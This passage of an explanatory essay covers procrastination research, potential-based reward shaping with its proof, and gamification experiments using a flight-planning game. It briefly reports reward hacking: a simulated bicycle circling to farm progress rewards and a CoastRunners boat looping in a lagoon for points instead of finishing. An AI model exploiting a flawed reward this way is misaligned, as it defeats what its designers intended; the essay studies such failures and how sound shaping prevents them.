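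*Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* provides some independent support. People judged mentally demanding tasks, such as typing backward, that they would do at various times up to a month later. They would receive all payments one month after the experiment, so the delay of the reward could not affect their choices. Delaying a task made it more acceptable only when the task required a lot of effort.

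Zhang and Ma suggest reducing procrastination by shortening the wait for a reward. But the people with the forms could be paid as soon as they finished, and almost all of them still delayed to some extent. If the effort of working today is the main obstacle, the reward for that work has to be large enough to outweigh it, as well as prompt.

### Urgent tasks and easy patients

People who put off an important task often spend the time on other work. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) tested whether urgency alone could make a less rewarding task attractive. They offered volunteers two versions of the same task. According to the newsletter Why We Buy, one paid five chocolates and was available for 24 hours, while the other paid three and expired after 10 minutes. The Press Herald reported that 31 per cent of people chose the smaller reward when it had the short deadline, compared with 13.3 per cent when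 neither version was urgent.

The deadline should not have mattered, because the instructions made clear that the work would take only three minutes (Government Executive, 2018). Zhu, Yang and Hsee called the result the mere urgency effect. They also found it with monetary rewards, when some people chose an urgent task for a $20 gift card over a less urgent one for $25. People who considered themselves very busy were much more likely to make this choice, according to the Press Herald.

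The pull of immediate reward does not seem to explain this result. Both versions took the same time and people could start either one immediately, so someone who cared only about the next reward would have chosen the five chocolates. Beating a deadline may instead be rewarding in itself, or deadlines may attract attention regardless of reward. The experiment also involved a single choice with little at stake, and more than two thirds of people still chose the larger reward.

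The stakes are higher in a hospital. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 90,000 visits to an emergency department over two years. Doctors there chose their next patient from a shared queue, in which about 18 per cent of patients had less serious conditions. Each additional patient in a doctor's care raised the odds of choosing one of these easier patients by 18 per cent. If a doctor initially had an 18 per cent chance of choosing an easier patient, one more patient in the doctor's care would raise that chance to about 21 per cent, and five more to about a third.

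KC and colleagues called this task completion bias. Patients arrive at random, so doctors have limited control over how busy they are, and the workload itself plausibly changed their choices. Easier patients also left sooner, which made doctors look more productive in the short term.

Over the longer term, the doctors most inclined to choose easy patients under pressure worked more slowly and brought in less revenue. The 2020 published version of *Task Selection and Workload*, which used six years of data, found that choosing easier patients seemed to increase the number a doctor treated per shift, but was associated with lower output after adjusting for the complexity of the cases. Doctors also learned less from easy cases, as measured by improvement in their treatment times. The evidence for these drawbacks is weaker than the evidence that workload affects choice, since doctors who prefer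 easy patients may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Choosing the easier patient can also be sensible. If one patient needs an hour and another needs three, treating the shorter case first means they leave after 2.5 hours on average instead of 3.5. KC and colleagues note that practitioners commonly learn this rule to minimise average waiting times. But it does not always save time. They describe a study by Ibañez and colleagues in which radiologists often moved the shortest task in their queue to the front, and worked more slowly overall when they rearranged the queue, probably because searching for the next task took time.

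Debt is a clearer case of completion for its own sake. In research by Amar and colleagues that KC and colleagues cite, people paid off small debts with low interest instead of reducing larger debts with higher interest, which left them with fewer debts but more interest to pay.

A laboratory experiment was supposed to explain the doctors' behaviour, but its results are hard to rely on. The 2017 paper attributes the preference for easy tasks to the good feeling of completing something, and the 2020 version to fatigue and a sense of progress. One of the four researchers, Francesca Gino, ran the experiment. After she was accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies, her co-authors used the website Many Co-Authors to report who had handled the data in their joint work. All three of her co-authors on the hospital paper stated there that they had never had the raw data from the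 laboratory experiment and that Gino had no part in collecting the hospital data. The finding that busy doctors choose easier patients therefore does not depend on her work, but the explanation that finishing feels rewarding largely does.

### Relief as an immediate reward

The psychologists Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl offer the main rival explanation of procrastination. They argue that people delay to escape unpleasant feelings about a task, such as boredom, anxiety or self-doubt. Putting the task off brings relief now but harms the person's longer-term goals.

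This account is largely compatible with the reward account, because relief is an immediate reward. In the report example, the 0.2 for an afternoon off could come from no longer having to worry about the report. Some theories combine the two ideas. *Future optimism group based on the chronological stress view* describes a temporal decision model by Zhang and Feng in which people discount a task's unpleasantness as well as its usefulness, so the task seems less unpleasant if they plan to do it tomorrow. This closely resembles the discounting of effort.

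If any feeling can count as a reward, the immediate-reward theory can explain any delay after the fact by assuming that the person felt enough relief. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers measure relief separately, before they see who delays.

Some evidence suggests that unpleasantness in general is not the whole explanation. Steel found that neuroticism, a general tendency to experience negative emotions, was only weakly connected with procrastination, although the unpleasantness of the particular task strongly predicted it. Le Bouc and Pessiglione found that how people discounted punishments, such as mild electric shocks or losing their phone for some hours, did not predict delay, while how they discounted effort did. They mention that people also put off redeeming gift vouchers, which takes some effort, though the delay is hard to see as an escape from distress.

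Bad feelings can make people act sooner. Tannira and Bettencourt model a loss of fixed size that also causes dread while the person waits for it. If the daily dread, as a share of the loss, is greater than the daily discount rate, it is best to take the loss immediately. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a day, waiting is still better if daily dread equals 2.5 per cent of the loss, but not if it equals 7.5 per cent. The emotional account therefore holds only if the feelings fade when the person puts the task away. Someone who worries about an unopened bill all week gets little relief from leaving it unopened. Researchers could test this account by asking people how they feel during the delay, as well as when they decide to delay.

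An experiment could also change feelings and rewards separately. It could pay people for each chapter on the day they write it, instead of paying the same total at the end. If they then delayed less but found the writing just as unpleasant, that would be evidence that the timing of rewards has its own effect. If reducing their anxiety about the chapter also reduced delay, with the payment unchanged, it would show that feelings matter too. Existing treatments do not separate the two. Mindfulness training, for example, reduces procrastination, but Zhang and Ma describe it as one of the most promising ways to reduce discounting as well.

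*Breaking Procrastination Down* (Garg and Schooler, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Garg and Schooler asked 238 people to spend 15 minutes on a task they had been avoiding. A control group just worked on it. A second group first recalled the satisfaction of crossing items off a list, then divided the task into three to five steps. A third group did the same and saw a short message of praise after each step. Halfway through, people rated how much they wanted to continue. The average was 4.3 in the control group, 6.5 in the group with steps but no praise, and 7.4 in the group with both.

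The task became slightly less unpleasant and mood improved slightly in all three groups, but the groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The steps and praise therefore seem to have made people more willing to work without making the task feel less unpleasant. Garg and Schooler describe an earlier online experiment with 1,035 people that fits this result. It combined naming one's feelings, planning a small step and choosing a reward. People then saw more benefit in doing the task and said they were more likely to do it, but naming their feelings did not make the task less unpleasant.

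However, Garg and Schooler did not assign people to groups at random. Participants picked one of three listings with identical descriptions, and the main results are their ratings of themselves. The greater willingness also did not lead to more finished tasks. Between 91 and 95 per cent of people in every group finished within the 15 minutes, so steps or praise could have raised that share only slightly.

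## The bicycle that rode in circles, and the theorem on safe shaping rewards

Garg and Schooler's participants had at most five steps to complete, so nobody could collect praise indefinitely. A learner may earn more reward by never finishing the task if it can repeat a rewarded step without limit.

The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program by trial and error to balance on a simulated bicycle and, at the same time, ride it to a particular place. A reward given only on arrival would have taught the program nothing until it first arrived, so they also rewarded it for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance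 under reward transformations* (2016).

On every lap, the bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to the goal and was not penalised for moving away. If the goal lay outside a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle was rewarded for getting 40 metres closer on each lap. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) retells the story with the circles around the goal instead, but the location hardly matters, because any loop on which the distance to the goal rises and falls earns some reward on each lap.

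OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and trained a program to maximise it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

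Each program had found a good way to maximise the reward it was given. The circling did not come from short-sighted planning or a wrong estimate of that reward, so more training or better planning would have made it more reliable.

### One point for every finished item

The same thing can happen with the three-day report. Suppose its writer installs an app that awards one point for every finished item. A day of work on the report counts as an item, and so does answering the day's messages. Answering them takes the whole day, is worth 0.3 in itself, and leaves progress on the report unchanged. New messages arrive every morning.

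Without the points, answering messages forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, less than the 4.3 for writing the report. With the points, each day of messages brings 1.3, so answering them forever is worth 13. The three days of work now bring −1, −1 and 11, so the report is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 11, or about 7.

A far-sighted writer will now answer messages forever, even when the report is one day from completion, because finishing it would bring 11 and messages are still worth 13. A myopic writer also answers messages at the start, as they would have done without the points, but would finish a report that needed only one more day, as under the manager's reward for revised drafts. Any award above about 0.18 points per item is enough to make answering messages the best policy from the first morning.

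### A payment for arriving and a charge for leaving

What both the bicycle and the app lack is a charge for losing ground or standing still. Potential-based shaping supplies one. A potential function Φ (phi) gives every state a number, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward F for each step is the discounted potential of the state the chooser enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The new reward is r + F, where r is the original reward.

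In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about such rewards. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) restate and extend it in *Calculus on MDPs*. If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and F has the form above, then r + F and r have the same optimal policies for any original rewards and any probabilities of moving between states. If F does not have this form, adding it changes the optimal policies for some rewards and probabilities.

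The proof that potential-based shaping is safe takes a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first N steps:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. Only the two ends remain:

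γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

As N grows, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on what the chooser does, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy remains the best, and a policy that was 0.5 worse than the best is still 0.5 worse. This holds even for a randomly chosen potential, although such a potential would not be useful.

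For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, the shaping reward would then be +1 for each metre towards the goal and −1 for each metre away, so it would total zero over a full lap.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the guarantee as ensuring that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from shaping. This is not quite right when rewards are discounted and potentials are negative. A bicycle that stays 100 metres from the goal with γ = 0.99 receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 over an endless ride. But a bicycle that rides straight to the goal also collects shaping rewards worth 100, plus the reward for arriving. A loop can therefore earn a positive total shaping reward, but never more than the alternatives.

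### Why no other form is always safe

The other half of the theorem is fairly simple to explain. Suppose routes A and B start in the same state, and a shaping reward adds 1 more in total along A than along B. If B is better by 0.5 under the original rewards, the shaping reward makes A better by 0.5. A shaping reward that is safe for all original rewards must therefore add the same total along every route from a given state.

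This total, G(s), is the shaping reward for the first step plus the discounted total from the next state onward, so G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = G(s) − γG(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −G.

This argument requires that the agent can choose between the two routes. Ng, Harada and Russell ensured this by assuming that any state might follow any other, but a designer can usually rule out some transitions. Someone training a robot to cross a building may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot jump from one end to the other. Jenner and colleagues prove that the result still holds with this kind of partial knowledge, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

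A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless. In the report example, an award of 0.1 points per item is not potential-based, yet writing the report remains the best policy. But confirming this required calculating the value of the messages and of the report. Potential-based shaping is useful to designers who can't do such calculations for every task.

### Endings

In the proof, N grows without limit, but many tasks end. If the last state is s_N, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum. The chooser's actions can affect that term because different actions can lead to different final states.

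*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first ending and 109 for the second, so shaping makes the first ending the better choice, even though its original reward is lower. This happens for any γ above about 0.1.

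The theorem still holds, because it treats an ending as a state in which the chooser stays forever and receives nothing but the shaping reward. The chooser receives 900 on entering the worthless ending and then −100 at every later step, since 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. Discounted to the moment of choosing between the endings, those later penalties total −900 and cancel the initial 900. A program that stops on arrival never applies them.

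Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero. This does not work, because the states just before the two endings can have misleading potentials. The solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero instead. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the chooser has built up, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) on every route.

This applies to every state where an attempt stops, including when training cuts attempts off after a fixed number of steps. A state can keep its usual potential in attempts that only pass through it.

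In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length with the final potential set to zero. They also show that a bonus for a particular kind of action, such as checking one's work, can change the best policy because it can make unnecessary checks worthwhile. They avoid this problem by rewarding only the quality of the final result.

### Advice that experience can overrule

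*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that warned against rewarding the capture of chess pieces, recommended putting advice into a program's initial value estimates instead. Potential-based shaping has the same effect.

Wiewiora shows this for Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of each action in each state. After every step it compares the estimate with what happened:

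error = r + γ × (the highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)

It then moves the estimate by a fraction of the error. Suppose two programs have the same experiences. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. On the first step, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first program's error, and the higher initial estimates add the same amount to the second program's error. The errors are equal, so both programs change their estimates by the same amount, and the same argument applies to each later step.

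Suppose the potential is the long-term value of the report, all other initial estimates are zero, and both programs take the first afternoon off. The shaped program's error is 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3 − 4.3 = −0.23. The other program receives only the 0.2, but its initial estimate is 4.3, so its error is also 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3 − 4.3 = −0.23.

The second program's estimates always stay higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two programs also behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, and the program corrects it with enough experience.

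The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change what is optimal, but it doesn't limit how long a learner takes to discover it. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to find, initial estimates that are too low can make the time needed to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. Estimates that are too high avoid this problem in tasks without chance events.

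The equivalence does not extend to a person who can see the points in advance. Both programs start with equal estimates for working and taking the afternoon off, and must try each option to find out which is better. Someone who sees that an afternoon off scores −0.23 and a day of work scores 0 can choose correctly on the first morning.

### Long-term value as the potential

Those two scores come from setting the potential equal to V*. The expected shaped reward for an action is then

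E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the difference between the value of the action and the value of the best action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call it the optimal advantage in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so a myopic chooser who picks the highest immediate reward also picks the best action for the long term. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the long-term value of every state becomes zero. No future step can bring more than zero on average, so the chooser gains nothing by looking ahead.

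For the report, the shaped rewards are:

| Days done | Shaping reward for working | Total for working | Shaping reward for putting off | Total for putting off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |

Each of the first two days of work now earns 2, which exactly offsets the effort. The third day loses 10 because the report has ended and its potential drops to zero. An afternoon off still earns 0.2, but the penalty for a day without progress is larger. Answering messages would score −0.13 on the first day, so the endless inbox no longer encourages procrastination.

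Choosers between the two extremes also do well. Suppose someone ranks plans by giving full weight to today's shaped reward and any nonnegative weights to later ones. The best plan has a total of zero, since each of its steps scores zero. A plan that begins with a worse action has a negative total, because its first term is negative and no later term is positive. The chooser therefore takes an action that is best for the long term, and does so again the next day even if the weights have changed.

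This covers the present-biased writer with β = 0.85, who valued starting today at 3.36 and starting tomorrow at 3.49. Shaped rewards change those values to 0 and −0.23, so the writer now prefers to start today. Whether the writer is naive or sophisticated no longer matters, because there is no temptation to foresee.

The result assumes that the person counts effort, pleasure and points at the same rate. Le Bouc and Pessiglione's findings on effort suggest that people may not. If today's effort feels 18 per cent greater than it is and the points count at face value, a first day of work seems to score −2.36 + 2 = −0.36. Putting it off scores −0.23, so the writer delays despite the points. The result also assumes that the writer cares about the points.

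When chance affects the outcome, the best action scores zero only on average. A day of good work can score below zero because a client changed the brief, and an afternoon off can score above zero because the client extended the deadline. This could mislead someone who judges an action by its latest score, but not someone who knows the averages.

### When the potential is only an estimate

A designer must already have solved the problem to set the potential to V*. Shaping then only passes the solution on to someone who cannot compute it or would not act on it. If nobody has the solution, the designer needs an estimate of V*.

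However poor the estimate used as Φ in the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the theorem guarantees that the shaping reward won't change which policy is best for a far-sighted chooser, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a myopic one.

Suppose the writer's app overestimates the value of every unfinished state by 20 per cent, giving potentials of 5.16, 8.4 and 12. Working scores 0.4 on each of the first two days and putting it off scores less than zero, so the myopic writer works on both days. On the third day, finishing brings 10 and loses a potential of 12, for a score of −2, while putting it off scores 0.2 + 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1. The writer therefore stops one day before the end, where a myopic writer without an app would have finished at once. An overestimate of 9 per cent is enough to cause this. If the app underestimates all values by 10 per cent or more, the writer never starts.

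But the potentials do not have to be exact either. Potentials of 0, 3 and 6, or three points for each day of work done, are far from the true values of 4.3, 7 and 10. With them, the three days of work score 0.7, 0.4 and 4, while putting off each day's work scores 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, so the myopic writer finishes on time. The writer compares only r + γΦ(s′) between the actions available today, so the estimate just has to make progress look worthwhile at each step and not make an almost finished report look better than a finished one. Two points for each day of work would be too few, because the first day would then score −0.2, against 0.2 for an afternoon off.

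Recent work on machine learners mostly accepts the weaker guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), on programs that write mathematical proofs, describes the value function as an ideal potential, which would rise with each valid step and collapse at the first error. Since the true values are unknown, the paper uses this potential as a model of a good signal and makes no formal claim that the optimal policies are preserved.

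Other researchers keep improving the estimate during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. For the sum to telescope, the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state has to use the same estimate as the amount added when it entered. If a state had a potential of 7 on arrival and the designer raises it to 9 before the agent leaves, the two amounts no longer cancel.

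Many modern programs also store past experience and learn from it again later, so rewards based on an old potential can mix with new ones. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines the conditions under which the guarantee still holds when experience is reused this way, and considers it an open question how fast a shaping reward can change before it makes learning unstable.

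The far-sighted chooser loses its protection if the designer estimates the shaped reward directly instead of estimating a potential. Knox and colleagues studied this in small grid worlds. They generated artificial preferences between short stretches of behaviour, based on how far each stretch fell short of the best possible, and had a program learn the optimal advantage from them. One agent then took the action with the highest learned score, while another treated the scores as rewards and maximised their long-run sum.

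The two agents would have behaved identically if the scores had been exact, but the scores were learned, and errors in them could give a loop of states a positive total. The far-sighted agent would then go round that loop forever, like the boat in the lagoon. If every loop had a negative total, the far-sighted agent would always head for an ending, even in worlds where it should have kept going. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

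Knox and colleagues also tested a correction that subtracts the highest learned score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores zero. In 90 grid worlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. Both agents can still be wrong, because the correction does not make the scores more accurate, but looking ahead no longer causes additional mistakes.

### A bonus for every day

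The exact scores for the report would look discouraging on a screen, because three days of hard work earn 0 each and an afternoon off earns −0.23. A designer might reasonably want to add 1 to every day's score until the report is finished, so that a day of work earns 1 and an afternoon off earns 0.77.

The myopic writer still works, because 1 is more than 0.77. A far-sighted writer compares whole plans. Writing the report brings a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, because the bonus stops once the report is done. Putting it off forever brings 0.77 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.7, so the best policy is now never to start. Any daily bonus above about 0.32 has the same effect. The reward worked for every kind of chooser before the bonus was added, but now it works only for people who do not look ahead.

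The same uncertainty about constants arises when programs learn rewards from human comparisons, a common method in training language models. Knox and colleagues point out that if people compare stretches of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how well the rewards fit their answers. The comparisons therefore don't determine the constant, although it can determine whether ending a task is desirable. One remedy is to include steps after the task ends in the comparisons and fix the reward for those steps at zero. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, this brought the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

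Holding the potential at −10 until the report is finished is a safe way to give a far-sighted writer a bonus of 1 a day. For every day on which the report remains unfinished, the shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. On the day it is finished, the potential rises to zero and the shaping reward is 10, which is the 1 for that day plus 9 to replace all the later bonuses that the writer gives up by finishing. With this added to the exact scores, the three days of work earn 1, 1 and 10, for a discounted total of 10, while putting the report off forever earns 7.7. The myopic writer also works every day, and neither writer sees a negative score.

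But any ending earns the bonus of 10. If the writer could also cancel the report for a reward of 0, cancelling on the first morning would score 10 − 4.3 = 5.7. A far-sighted writer would finish the report instead, because that brings 10 in total, but a myopic writer would compare 5.7 with the 1 for a day's work and cancel.

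## A flight-planning game in which the best route starts with a loss

With exact shaping, the report writer could choose well by looking only at today's scores, provided that they acted on the points. Lieder and Griffiths (2016), in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, tested whether real people do. In their online game, players fly a plane between six cities and gain or lose points on each flight. Two flights leave each city:

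| From | Better flight | Other flight |
|---|---|---|
| Smithsville | to Jonesville, +140 | to Brownsville, +30 |
| Jonesville | to Williamsville, −30 | to Clarksville, −70 |
| Williamsville | to Bakersville, −70 | to Brownsville, −30 |
| Bakersville | to Smithsville, −30 | to Williamsville, +30 |
| Clarksville | to Bakersville, −30 | to Smithsville, −70 |
| Brownsville | to Jonesville, +30 | to Clarksville, −30 |

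Each round starts in a random city and has a 1 in 6 chance of ending after every flight, so a round lasts six flights on average and the discount factor is 5/6.

The best route is a loop from Smithsville to Jonesville, Williamsville, Bakersville and back to Smithsville. One lap earns 140 − 30 − 70 − 30 = 10 points. A player who joins the loop anywhere but Smithsville has to lose points first. To stay on the loop, the player must choose a loss of 70 over a loss of 30 in Williamsville, and a loss of 30 over a gain of 30 in Bakersville. The game is based on one that Quentin Huys and colleagues used to show that people often miss the best plan when it passes through a large loss.

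### From four flights ahead to one

The choice at Jonesville shows why a player has to plan four flights ahead. Looking one flight ahead happens to favor the right choice, Williamsville, because losing 30 is better than losing 70. Looking three flights ahead wrongly favors Clarksville, because flying there, on to Smithsville and back to Jonesville totals −70 − 70 + 140 = 0, while the best three flights that begin with Williamsville lose 30. The Williamsville route reaches the 140 only on the fourth flight, which brings its total to 10.

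Flying through Clarksville and then Bakersville also totals 10 over four flights, but the loss of 70 comes first. This makes the route about 7 points worse on average, because the player may avoid later losses when a round ends early.

Shaping with V* as the potential removes the need for this planning. In Williamsville, for example, the player can fly to Bakersville, which has a long-term value of 48.9, or to Brownsville, which has a long-term value of −15.3. The flight to Bakersville is worth −70 + (5/6) × 48.9 = −29.2, and the flight to Brownsville is worth −42.8. Subtracting Williamsville's own value of −29.2 gives scores of 0 and about −13.5, and the player only has to pick the flight with the higher score.

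The experiment's map showed these scores as 2 and −12 because Lieder and Griffiths added about 1.5 to every flight to keep the map's average payoff unchanged. A similar daily bonus ruined the scores for the three-day report, but in the flight game no choice makes a round longer or shorter. Every policy averages six flights, so each gains about 9 points and their ranking stays the same.

Lieder and Griffiths point out that adding a constant b to every step is the same as lowering the potential of every state by b / (1 − γ), which is 9 here.

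### Four versions of the map

The first experiment compared four versions of the map. The analysis covered 186 people, who each played 24 rounds for a bonus that depended on their rank within their group. One group saw the original payoffs and another saw payoffs shaped with V*.

A third group's payoffs used a rough potential based on distance. Smithsville, the city with the most profitable flight, had a potential of 140. Cities one flight away had 70, and cities two flights away had 0. The fourth group received a flat bonus of 50 for every flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville but no penalty for moving away, so this bonus was not potential-based.

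These are the payoffs that the three groups with added rewards saw, with the better flight first in each pair:

| From | V* as potential | Distance as potential | Flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsville | 2 or −76 | 8 or −102 | 119 or 9 |
| Jonesville | 2 or −5 | −22 or −4 | −51 or −41 |
| Williamsville | 2 or −12 | −4 or −22 | −41 or −51 |
| Bakersville | 2 or −42 | 24 or −32 | −1 or 9 |
| Clarksville | 2 or 0 | −34 or −16 | −51 or −41 |
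| Brownsville | 2 or −4 | 38 or 36 | 9 or −1 |

The researchers measured performance in the original points, whatever payoffs people saw. The next table compares the median participant with two imaginary players. The myopic player always takes the flight with the higher payoff on the map, and the far-sighted player maximises those payoffs over the whole round. The imaginary players' results follow from the payoffs and the chance of stopping.

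| Version of the map | Myopic player, points per round | Far-sighted player, points per round | Median participant, points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | −29 | 9 | −18.75 |
| V* as potential | 9 | 9 | 5.00 |
| Distance as potential | −6 | 9 | −5.00 |
| Flat bonus | −45 | −7 | −21.25 |

With the original payoffs, the median participant did better than a myopic player but far worse than a far-sighted one. This suggests people looked ahead, but not far enough. Most avoided the flight from Williamsville to Bakersville because of its large immediate loss.

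Shaping with V* largely solved that problem and raised the median to a small gain. The improvement over the original map was plausibly between 15 and 36 points a round. People also chose faster, taking 1.14 seconds per flight instead of 1.72. The one small drawback was in Brownsville, where the better flight had originally been an obvious choice, at +30 against −30. Shaping narrowed the gap to +2 against −4, and slightly more people chose wrongly.

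The distance-based potential also helped, but less. It made the better flight look better immediately in Smithsville, Williamsville and Bakersville, and people's choices improved in all three. In Jonesville and Clarksville it made the worse flight look better, and people's choices there got worse.

### How the flat bonus created a shortcut

The flat bonus did not improve performance. From Jonesville, a player can fly to Clarksville and then to Smithsville, earning the bonus of 50 on each flight. The flight back to Jonesville costs nothing extra, so this loop earns 100 in bonuses every three flights. The best route also earns 100 in bonuses per lap, for the flights to Bakersville and Smithsville, but a lap takes four flights.

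With the original payoffs, a lap of the shortcut earned 0 points and a lap of the best route earned 10. On the map this group saw, the shortcut earned 37 points in three flights and the best route only 26 in four. This group flew the shortcut much more often than the people who had the original payoffs.

As in the bicycle example, the flaw is that progress earns a reward but undoing it brings no penalty. Participants did not know that anyone had altered the payoffs. Those who took the shortcut played well given the payoffs they could see, so better planning would not have led them to the best route.

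Practice did not lead players with the flat bonus to the best route either. Lieder and Griffiths compared the first five rounds with the last five and found that these players made the correct choice in Jonesville less often in the later rounds. Players with the distance-based potential made it more often, although their map also made Clarksville look better at first sight. On that map, a lap of the shortcut brought −4 − 16 + 8 = −12 and a lap of the best route brought +6, so players who kept track of their totals could discover the mistake.

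People with the flat bonus chose as quickly as those with V*-based shaping, at 1.12 seconds per flight. Quick decisions therefore showed only that the map made choices look easy, not that the choices were good.

### Stars that people had to add up

Changing the payoffs is rarely possible outside a laboratory. An employer might change a pay scheme, but an app designer can usually only add points. The second experiment therefore tested whether stars with no monetary value could have the same effect. It used the same map, with all payoffs divided by ten and shown as dollars, and the analysis included 316 people.

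Stars raised the player's rank from trainee pilot towards senior captain. One group saw no stars, and another saw payoffs that already included the shaping reward. A third group saw the original payoffs alongside the shaping reward, which was shown as a number of stars. The fourth also saw the original payoffs, but each flight's stars showed the payoff and the shaping reward combined.

| What players saw | Median result per round |
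|---|---|
| Original payoffs only | −$0.73 |
| Shaping built into the payoffs | +$0.42 |
| Stars for the shaping reward alone | −$0.50 |
| Stars for payoff and shaping reward combined | +$0.17 |

The combined stars helped about as much as building the reward into the payoffs, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The separate stars had no significant effect, although they contained all the information needed to find the best route.

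From Williamsville, for example, the flight to Bakersville showed −$7 and 7.9 stars, and the flight to Brownsville showed −$3 and 2.6 stars. Adding each pair gives 0.9 and −0.4, so Bakersville is better. The instructions included the tip that the flight with the highest sum of stars and dollars was the most profitable. But players had to do two sums before each flight, and looking at the stars alone could mislead them. From Smithsville, the better flight had fewer stars, with $14 and −13.1 stars against $3 and −9.8 stars for the other.

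The main obstacle seems to have been the need to add stars to dollars, rather than the large negative numbers. *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018) reports a follow-up with 290 people that raised all the separate stars by the same amount, so that the best flight from every city had a positive number. The separate stars still brought no significant improvement, while the combined stars again did.

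Combined stars already include the payoff, so players risk counting it twice. In Williamsville, the stars were 0.9 for Bakersville and −0.4 for Brownsville. A myopic player who added the dollars again would get −6.1 and −3.4 and fly to Brownsville. Players were therefore told in the instructions that they could earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars.

### Following a computed answer

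That instruction comes close to giving people the answer. A computer had solved the game in advance, and the stars marked the best flight from every city. The experiments show that people will use such a solution if it is easy to read, but not that points work better than other ways of presenting it, because no group saw, for instance, an arrow pointing to the best flight.

Lieder argues that direct advice would probably undermine people's motivation because it conflicts with their need for autonomy, whereas points leave them free to choose. This may matter for goals that people set themselves, but it is hard to test in a game where everyone wants a high score. The comparison with the flat bonus is more informative because it shows that a plausible reward for progress can fail in a problem with only six states, and that the form of the reward affects what people learn from practice.

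The game also represents only one kind of short-sightedness. Players received their bonus at the end, regardless of which flight had earned it, so a preference for earlier money cannot explain their mistakes. The better flight did not take more effort either. Players probably went wrong because planning was difficult or because they did not want to consider routes with large losses. A procrastinator may know that the report should come first and still put it off. For that person, the points have to motivate as well as inform, and the flight game did not test whether they can.

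### After the stars are gone

Someone who relies on stars may stop planning, and then do worse than before when the stars are removed. The researchers took this concern seriously because people adapt how far they look ahead to their situation. A preliminary follow-up suggested that playing with stars did not harm later decisions on the same map. This is reassuring, but it does not show that stars have a lasting benefit, and the follow-up did not test decisions in a different setting.

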